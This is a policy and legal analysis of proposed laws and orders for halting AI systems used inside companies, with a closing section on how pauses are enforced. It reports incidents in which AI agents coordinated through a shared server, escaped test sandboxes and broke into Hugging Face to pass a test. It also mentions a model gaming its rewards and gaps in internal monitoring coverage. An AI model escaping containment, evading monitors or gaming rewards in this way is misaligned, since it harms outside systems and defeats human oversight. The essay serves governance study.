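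The officials who read the summaries are close to being cleared overseers, because they see confidential material about systems the public doesn't know exist, but they cannot order a company to change or stop anything. The Attorney General can sue a company that fails to report or makes a false statement, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that accurately reports an alarming risk and keeps the system running might not be breaking any rule, unless its own framework requires it to stop. In November 2026, California had to ask a judge to stop OpenAI's conduct.

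SB 53 lets California's Attorney General or emergency office send reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. The state could learn of a danger inside a company and tell the Commerce Department, which has halted access to a model before. California would then depend on a federal administration that has tried to limit the states' power to regulate AI to act.

New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. It also requires quarterly summaries on internal use, and it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Developers have to register with a state office and renew every two years, so New York should know which companies it oversees, while California has to work that out for itself. But the law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it does not protect whistleblowers. Toner calls the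 laws of California, New York and Illinois a good first step.

### Three gaps in the rules for internal systems

Kwon and Casper compared the rules of the European Union, California and New York, along with a federal bill, as they stood in January 2026. They found the same three weaknesses in all four and trace them to laws designed for products that a company finishes and then sells.

They call the first "scope ambiguity", meaning it is unclear which internal systems a law covers. California and New York require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither state says how much use counts as extensive. A company could run a system for months and say it is still being tested. Europe's research exemptions are similarly unclear.

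The second gap is that companies check a system at fixed points while the system keeps changing. Developers release products in versions because customers expect them to stay the same from month to month, but an internal system has no such customers. Kwon and Casper imagine one that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. The company usually decides how large a change must be to require one. European rules require a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, but they also leave the developer to judge when that has happened.

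The third gap is information. The state offices receive summaries but not the test results behind them, and they cannot check whether a summary is accurate. European officials can demand far more, but they have to know what to ask for.

The June order avoided the first gap because Lutnick named the two models. But he could name them only because Anthropic had announced them. Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5 because it was on sale, and might never have seen it if Anthropic had kept it internal. An order that names a model can also go out of date, since a developer may train a successor with a new name within months.

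Cleared overseers inside a company would mostly close the third gap. They could read the test results and find out which systems exist. They would help less with the first two, because an overseer who finds a dangerous system still needs a rule that covers it. If the rule lets the company decide when a change matters, the overseer can disagree with that decision but not overrule it.

### What other US statutes might support

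Before the June order, LawAI reviewed what the federal government could do without a new law. It concluded that existing powers could not support a full system of oversight, although several could support part of one.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government steer industry for national defence, is the most useful law for gathering information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers tell the Commerce Department about their training of powerful models and the results of their safety tests. The duty covered unreleased models too. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later President could reinstate it, but most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

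Another part of the Act lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies in the interests of national defence, and a company that acts under one has a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that AI developers could use such an agreement to pause together or set a common pace. This would address the antitrust concern about the White House Accord, but each company could still refuse to join.

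The Act's strongest power lets the President direct materials and services to whatever national defence requires. In theory, he could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. No President has used the power to allocate since the Cold War, not even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and LawAI thinks a President is unlikely to use it against an AI company.

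Government purchasing rules could also cover developers' internal work, but a company could avoid them by giving up its government contracts. To prevent this, LawAI proposes forbidding contractors to do business with developers that don't comply, and it expects courts to accept the ban. Their approval looks less certain now that a judge has struck down Hegseth's order to military contractors, although a published rule that applied to every developer would be easier to defend.

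The FTC may have the most direct remedy. It can act against business practices that are likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, before any injury occurs. In past cases about misused personal data, companies have settled by accepting outside audits and deleting the models they had built with the data. A similar settlement could require an AI developer to admit auditors or delete a dangerous model, even an unreleased one. The FTC would first have to show that the internal system threatened consumers. That would be easier for a system that had already broken into other companies' computers than for one that had only deceived its developers.

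Two emergency statutes are broader in their wording. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, but an American company running a model on its own computers for its own staff may have no such dealings to block. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets him close or take over certain devices that emit radio waves, in a war or national emergency. A broad reading might cover the computers in a data centre, which would let him stop a model regardless of who was using it. But Congress wrote the section for radio stations and equipment that could guide enemy aircraft, and LawAI doubts that courts would read it that broadly.

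## Proposed laws for stopping AI systems used only inside a company

Congress wrote the statutes on LawAI's list for exports, strategic materials and radio stations, and people have proposed new ones for AI. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ over who could order a halt, what would have to happen before they could order it, whether the order could cover a system no customer uses, and how a company could contest it. Congress had passed none of them by the start of December 2026.

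### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to stop its AI systems, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The developer would have to keep the technical ability to stop its own systems and use it when ordered. The Turkish news agency Anadolu notes that officials would get no direct access to the company's servers.

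The secretary could issue an order after finding that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
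- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

The last of these is very broad. Read literally, it covers a coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes, which is common and usually minor. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the incident. But the bill is narrow in that an incident must already have occurred. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the text gives the secretary no emergency power over a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen if the model has not yet been involved in an incident.

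An order could require the company to stop the system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. These are examples, so the secretary could also choose something milder. When writing the standing rules, the secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system, reduce its computing power, disable one capability or switch customers to an earlier version.

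A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no end date for an order and does not require the secretary to give the company written reasons, although Congress would get a report on the incident and the order.

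The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of about $67 billion a year, the higher fine would be roughly 11% of daily revenue. A company that expected to lose its lead by halting might decide to pay. The Attorney General could also ask a judge for an injunction, and the penalties for contempt of court would be harder for a company to budget for.

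The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, when all unfinished bills lapse. If there is no vote by then, he can reintroduce the bill with more influence, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

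### Does the bill cover unreleased systems?

Commentators have doubted that the bill would cover unreleased systems. Broadband Breakfast interprets it as applying only to systems offered to third parties, and the bill's wording partly supports that reading.

The secretary can give orders only to a "covered entity". That means a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would not cover a company that built a powerful system but never sold access to it, and it probably would not cover a government laboratory.

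OpenAI and Anthropic are in a different position, because they sell access to other models. The bill defines a "covered technology" only by the cost of the computing, not by release or revenue. So a company might become a covered entity through the model it sells, and its secret models would then be covered technologies if they cost enough to train. The secretary could order the company to stop "a covered technology", which could be a secret model.

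A developer would reply that the bill ties the obligations to the technology a developer makes available. It could add that a model must have earned $500 million in the previous year to be covered, which a new model cannot have done. Taken strictly, that second argument would exempt even a released model for its first months, which Lieu and Moran are very unlikely to have intended. The government's reading seems at least as good as the developer's, but Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence that applies the bill to every costly model a covered entity operates, released or not.

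The secretary could also settle it by rule. The bill requires the secretary to update both definitions every year, taking into account how companies deploy their systems. A later secretary could narrow the definitions in the same way.

The exemption for tests is a larger obstacle. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated, and one of the models had not been released. Anadolu and Broadband Breakfast both doubt that the incident would have triggered the bill. The government could argue that the exemption does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as happening "in a controlled environment", and agents inside another company's computers had left theirs. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Developers test unreleased models constantly, so they could describe many internal incidents as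 structured testing.

A cleared overseer would have no formal role. If one found that an internal model was hiding its actions from monitors during ordinary research, the overseer could tell the cybersecurity agency, which could then use its subpoena power. Otherwise the agency would depend on the company, which would have 15 days to report it.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as very slow. It appeared on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's order against his company, Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), his main request is a legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments.

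In his November essay, Amodei goes further. He notes that Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for models on sale, and he now wants developers to complete an assessment before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, describes the rest of the plan. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could use a defined administrative process to block internal training and use as well as release. Every frontier company would have to have embedded evaluators.

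Amodei also wants a federal agency to set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model must have at each one. He has in mind the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested Anthropic's new filter in June. The agency could block a model that crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. He prefers this to a general limit on computing power, presumably because a limit would also hold back developers with adequate safeguards.

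The power to act before danger is imminent is important. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, said that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under a rule like that, an agency would have to prove that disaster was close, using evidence from systems that even their developers do not fully understand. Bullock agreed with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. Amodei has said that passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. The next bill Anthropic supports will be evidence about both that commitment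 and Bullock's prediction.

The agency could also lengthen the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear chain reaction. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, and the law would probably make similar narrow exceptions.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, it might need six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous level. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days in total, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks even the longer waits are too short, and told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from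 speeding up dramatically.

Developers could also easily avoid the wait in some cases. They could improve a model in steps too small to trigger it, the weakness Kwon and Casper found in laws that check a system at fixed points. Some work on making models safer also makes them more useful, so a company could describe capability research as safety research. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this, because they would see what the model was working on.

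Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay shows that a large developer can wait six weeks to start training, although Anthropic chose the date and can change it.

### Tests that cannot stop internal use

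OpenAI's 2026 framework for federal regulation would require developers to submit new models to CAISI for evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing. In comments published in June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, also questioned OpenAI's plan for a new industry of private assessors, because a government team might be faster and more independent with only about five frontier developers to cover.

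This is weaker than the clinical hold it resembles, because CAISI could not delay a model even if it found the model dangerous. The test would also not cover models that are never put on sale.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a stricter testing programme in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Energy Department, which already runs secret nuclear weapons laboratories, would run it. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. Those that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The ban on release appears to depend on taking part in the tests, not on passing them. The department would then recommend a permanent system to Congress.

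The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so internal use would not count. The department could learn a great deal about an unreleased model, and its staff would fully qualify as cleared overseers, but they could not stop the company from using the model on its own computers.

### Halting everything, or halting by default

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, or deploy such a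 system if it was unreleased. The act would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some of its rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Under these bills, Congress would order the halt itself, so an overseer would not first have to find a problem or prove that a secret system is dangerous. The ban on training and fine-tuning would clearly apply inside a company. Whether a developer could keep using a finished model internally would depend on whether a court counted that use as deployment. The bills are with the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight Committee, and they are the least likely of these proposals to pass soon because they are so broad.

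*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a more gradual version. It would apply if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all mental tasks, and ran it as a single project. Congress would give binding authority to a civilian board of technical experts. Before each important step, the project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

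The steps include the start of training, the first internal use of a model, and any later expansion of its access to data, systems or computing power. The board could approve internal use for some purposes and refuse it for others. This would cover the gradual changes that the company-focused laws miss, at least when those changes involve new permissions.

Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run at once, through a designated colleague whom the project would keep away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. Staff would have to justify the pause within an hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer one. The board would decide whether to resume. The President could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a disloyal employee might use this power for sabotage, but thinks that requiring senior approval after the first hour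 would limit the damage.

She expects pauses to be necessary because nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. This makes the board's rule much stricter than it first appears. It would also put great pressure on the members, since a President who believed China was about to catch up would be unlikely to accept "not proven" for long.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a halt | Does it reach internal use? | How the developer can object |
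|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A listed incident outside testing | Disputed | Petition to the secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Amodei's November plan | A federal agency | Unacceptable risk, or missing safeguards | Yes | A process for Congress to define |
| OpenAI's framework | The developer | Nothing | No | No order to contest |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Release without taking part in tests | No | Ordinary lawsuit |
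| Sanders-Casar bills | Congress, then a new department | The law taking effect | Yes, for training | Ordinary lawsuit |
| National project board | Technical experts | No convincing safety case, or a staff alarm | Yes | Engineers argue their case to the board |

### Who may hold the power in the United States

None of these proposals gives the decision to the congressional intelligence committees, although they have the most experience of secret programmes. The Constitution would not allow a committee to order a company to stop running a model, because the order would change the company's legal rights. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a law that let either house of Congress cancel the Attorney General's decision not to deport someone, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change the legal rights of people outside the legislature only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting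 it to the President.

The same principle rules out the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, even though it has investigators with security clearances. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove, and it can remove the head of that office. Under *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), people appointed by congressional leaders cannot enforce the law either. Private evaluators such as METR could test models and make recommendations, but an agency would have to make the final decision.

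That leaves executive officials, commissioners appointed by the President, and judges. A President who could dismiss commissioners at will could replace any who ordered a halt he disliked. Congress is now less able to prevent this. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two members of independent boards out of office while they sued over their dismissals. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would face this problem most directly, because it would sit inside a project that the President ran and wanted to succeed. Judges are harder to remove, but they depend on others for the facts, as the surveillance court found.

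Congress can lawfully keep some control by requiring an agency to notify the committees and then wait a set time before allowing an internal use, which gives both houses a chance to pass a bill against it. The law on arms sales works this way, but the president can veto the bill. In 2019 both houses voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him.

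A permission that expires is a stronger check. If a law allowed the government to run a particular class of AI system for only a year, either house could end the permission by declining to renew it. The President could not veto a refusal to pass a bill. *Chadha* does not prevent this, because the expiry date would be part of a law that both houses passed and the President signed. Congress has long used such dates for surveillance powers, although the 2026 lapse of Section 702 shows that the details matter.

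### Secret evidence and the right to answer it

A company that receives a halt order has a constitutional right to due process, which normally means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes its property. But a cleared overseer's finding may rest on classified evidence that the government will not show the company.

The leading case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought several wind farm projects in Oregon, near restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls learned almost nothing about the reasons. The D.C. Circuit held that the government had to tell Ralls what it was doing,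 show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but did not have to reveal the classified evidence. The two sides settled in 2015.

The D.C. Circuit would also hear appeals under the AI Kill Switch Act, so its ruling in *Ralls* would probably apply even though the bill does not mention evidence. The developer of an internal AI system would usually be better off than Ralls, because most of the evidence against the system would be the developer's own logs and test results, which it could examine as closely as the government could. Classified evidence would matter more if the finding came from government testers using secret methods, or from intelligence that a foreign state had stolen the weights. Congress could let lawyers with security clearances see that evidence on the developer's behalf, as judges have done in cases brought by prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

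Emergency orders that come before any hearing are lawful if a hearing follows quickly. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining at once, partly because mine owners could get a prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act has a five-day limit similar to the one in that law. But the official who issued the order would also decide the petition, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. Anthropic waited more than six months for the D.C. Circuit to rule on its exclusion from Pentagon supply chains. A developer could lose its lead in that time, even if the order was unjustified. Having orders expire after 30 days unless a judge extended them would address this with little risk to safety, since the government could present its evidence again.

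### Free speech

Companies could also argue that a halt order violates the First Amendment. American appeals courts have treated computer code as expression, and in the 1990s researchers used that argument against export controls on encryption software. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are the protected speech of the company that built it. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they were.

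The free-speech argument against an order is weaker for internal use than for release. An order against publishing a model's weights would prevent publication in advance, and courts are very suspicious of such orders. An order to stop a model from writing training code would leave employees free to say whatever they liked. The Supreme Court's 2025 TikTok decision would also help the government. It upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned. The justices assumed that the law affected speech but accepted it because the government's concern was data collection, not the content of the videos. A halt based on a model's sabotage of its monitors would have a similar justification, but a halt based on the political slant of its answers would not.

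Retaliation is the more serious free-speech problem. An order that looks neutral is still unlawful if officials issue it to punish a company for its opinions. The California judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for this reason. Retaliation is hard to prove if the government can keep both its evidence and its order from the public, and a company may have to rely on a judge to notice that the claimed danger was a pretext.

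### Misuse, delay and capture

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) criticizes the proposals for leaving it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who decides, but its broad definition of lost control leaves the other two questions largely to the secretary. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar criticism of Amodei's November plan, saying that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials with power over it (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

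The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports this worry, since the newsletter Interconnects judged that hostility to Anthropic influenced it. But the order also weakens the case for doing nothing, because the administration issued it under existing law, without having to publish reasons or set an end date. A statute with defined triggers, written findings and quick review by a judge would constrain officials more than current law does. For this to work, Congress would have to make the new process the only lawful way to halt a model, because otherwise an administration could use export controls whenever that was easier.

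Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has argued for years that requiring government permission for new technology delays its benefits, and that governments should mostly use existing law to deal with harms as they appear. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, make much the same case. Their argument is strong for ordinary software, where mistakes are limited and courts can compensate the victims. It is less convincing for a system that might copy its own weights outside the company or damage the model that replaces it, because a lawsuit could not undo that. A halt on internal research also leaves existing products on sale, so customers would lose less than they would under a licensing system for releases.

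Delay would still reduce the American lead. Amodei himself calls a six-week wait "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day waiting period would equal half of a six-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models, but it would recur with each generation. Hot Air adds that no American law would bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes slowing them by tightening controls on advanced chips, and thezvi, who supports stronger rules than Amodei, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

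David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would burden its competitors. Eight months later he defended the June order against the company, so he evidently does not oppose all government halts. Hot Air argues more specifically that the people qualified to inspect AI companies come from a small circle with ties to Anthropic, and that licensing them as evaluators would give the company influence over its rivals. It also repeats a claim that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated a draft defining frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what the largest models now use. Amodei says he wants rules that fall entirely or mainly on frontier companies, but a threshold that low would cover many smaller ones. The Sanders-Casar bills use the same threshold.

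These problems have fairly simple partial remedies. Congress could set the threshold near the frontier and raise it over time, or use a revenue test like the AI Kill Switch Act's, which exempts start-ups. It could bar evaluators from taking money from the companies they inspect, or have government staff do the evaluations, as the Institute for Security and Technology suggests. Paying enough to attract staff from the companies would be harder.

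Critics who want tougher rules also worry that companies will capture their regulators. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so approving models one at a time would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This objection is strongest against a system where work continues unless an official proves danger, and weaker against Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, under which uncertainty would itself stop the work.

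### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto by President Trump would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in both parties in regulating frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

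Trump's Executive Order 14409 disclaimed mandatory licensing for new models, so the White House would probably resist Amodei's plan more than a power limited to emergencies. State laws are also in dispute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer. It would bar states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, and Lieu and Amodei also want federal rules to be a minimum. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which could provide the regular flow of information that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks.

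## Carrying out an order to pause and checking that it is obeyed

If Congress passes a law letting an agency halt AI work inside a company, and a cleared overseer's finding persuades the agency to use it, officials will have to decide exactly what should stop and then check whether it has. No government is known to have done this with a secret AI system. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which paused some of their own work in 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

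### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It runs the tests in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep the agents off the internet. In the summer of 2026 it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. The agents shared an internal server that supplied them with software.

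According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs began leaving messages for each other on that server in May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents in a hacking test took control of the server. A security alarm went off the next day. The staff on call traced the alarm to the test but advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the server, and responders found the break-in. They took the server offline, kept its data, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July.

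The next day agents reached the internet again, and they soon found another previously unknown flaw that let them out. They guessed that Hugging Face might have material that would help them pass the test, used credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack a day later.

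OpenAI had therefore stopped part of the work in time but restarted it too soon. Its staff repaired the flaw they knew about, but the incident response managers did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

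### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company soon restored a more secure way to run code, then decided on the remaining jobs one by one. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. In September, a configuration error gave another research model limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped more work.

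Anthropic found in July that Claude models had entered real computer systems during hacking tests because a contractor had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's pauses, along with an earlier one in April, when faulty training tasks were multiplying faster than staff could check them.

| Company and time | What stopped | How long | What had to happen first |
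|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training tasks | About a month | Staff repaired and re-certified faulty tasks |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, July and August | The largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
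| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, longer for some | Software that detects and blocks escape attempts |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | Contractors agreed to stricter practices |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Internet access barred and newly found flaws fixed |

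OpenAI restarted its largest run 39 days after it linked its agents to the attack, and *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI says these pauses were expensive, but both companies stayed in business and kept selling their existing models. A government order lasting a few weeks is therefore practical. But the companies chose the timing and scope of their own pauses, and they might find an order much harder to cope with if it came at a bad time.

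Outsiders checked the incidents more closely than the pauses. OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping it confirm what the agents had done, and that its own Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the decision of 27 June to let the test continue. Anthropic was planning a review of its own incidents with METR. As the companies described them, none of these reviews was meant to confirm that the paused work had stopped, so the public has only the companies' statements that it did.

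### What an order can name

A training run is the easiest thing to stop. Companies save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training, so they can halt a run and later resume from the last copy. In February Anthropic returned its Mythos Preview model to an earlier checkpoint, discarding three days of training, because the model had begun to game its rewards.

The order has to specify which models and which kinds of training it covers. OpenAI's two-week pause applied to models it intended to release, which on a plain reading excluded the research model that did most of the damage in July. The separate stop on running code and using internet tools probably covered that model. An order that copied the wording of the two-week pause could miss the most dangerous system in the company.

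An order could instead forbid a particular use of a model, such as writing code for its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait works this way. Such an order leaves the model available for other work, but inspectors then have to judge what each task is for.

The order could also take away a model's tools. A model that cannot run code or reach the internet can still answer questions in text, but it cannot break into anyone's computers by itself. This is probably the best first step when the danger comes from what an agent does, since a company can disconnect many jobs at once.

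Limiting compute slows work without ending it. For example, an agency might limit the next model to a tenth of the company's chips until the company explains a fault in the current one. Requiring more monitoring also slows work, but to a lesser degree. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a job running on 1,000 chips would need roughly 200 more for monitoring.

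An order can also cover the model's weights. It could bar the company from copying them or moving them to another site, or require the company to keep them offline. Deleting the weights would be permanent and would destroy the main evidence, so ordering deletion makes sense only if keeping them is more dangerous than losing what investigators could learn.

The controls for all of this must be in place before an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain them, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Homeland Security would have to issue rules for them within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

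### Why a partial stop may work better

A full stop would also halt the work needed to fix the problem. Before OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, it had teams of its own agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company then closed. Engineers could not have run that test with every model switched off. In August OpenAI also moved its safety and alignment jobs to the more secure environments before other research.

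But an exemption for all safety work would be too broad, because the July attack and Anthropic's incidents began in safety tests. Staff should be able to keep monitoring systems running, read logs, repair security flaws and study a model's weights on computers with no outside connection. Tests that let a model act should continue only with a sealed network, a limited number of agents and a person who can stop them. Customers could keep using older models that the finding does not concern.

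A partial stop is harder to check than a full one. If an order bans all use of a model, any sign that the model is running is evidence of a violation. If it permits safety research but bans product research, an inspector may find the same engineers using the same model on the same computers, and have to work out which kind of research they are doing. An agency that doubts its inspectors can tell the difference should ban more at the start and add exceptions as it learns how the company works.

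### What the company must keep

An order should require the company to save evidence before it repairs anything. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the model's weights and operational records and to confirm that they had carried out the order, according to Anadolu. OpenAI saved the crashed server's data on 5 July, which would have preserved the agents' messages and the changes they had made.

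Keeping the exact version of the model is as important as keeping the logs. To find out why Claude attacked real systems, Anthropic's researchers are running the models again in slightly altered versions of the original tests and examining their internal activity. They could not do this if the company had kept only a later version or had not saved the test environment. The company should also keep the rewards it used in training and the notes of staff who decided whether to stop, because an investigator would want to know why the responders of 27 June thought the test could continue.

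### How inspectors could check

Inspectors can start with the company's logs, comparing the days before and after the order. Scheduling software records which jobs ran, on which machines and for how long, and access records show who opened the weights. But logs cover only the systems that the company connects to them. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August and estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The logs should also be stored where the agents cannot alter them, since agents had controlled one of OpenAI's servers for more than a week.

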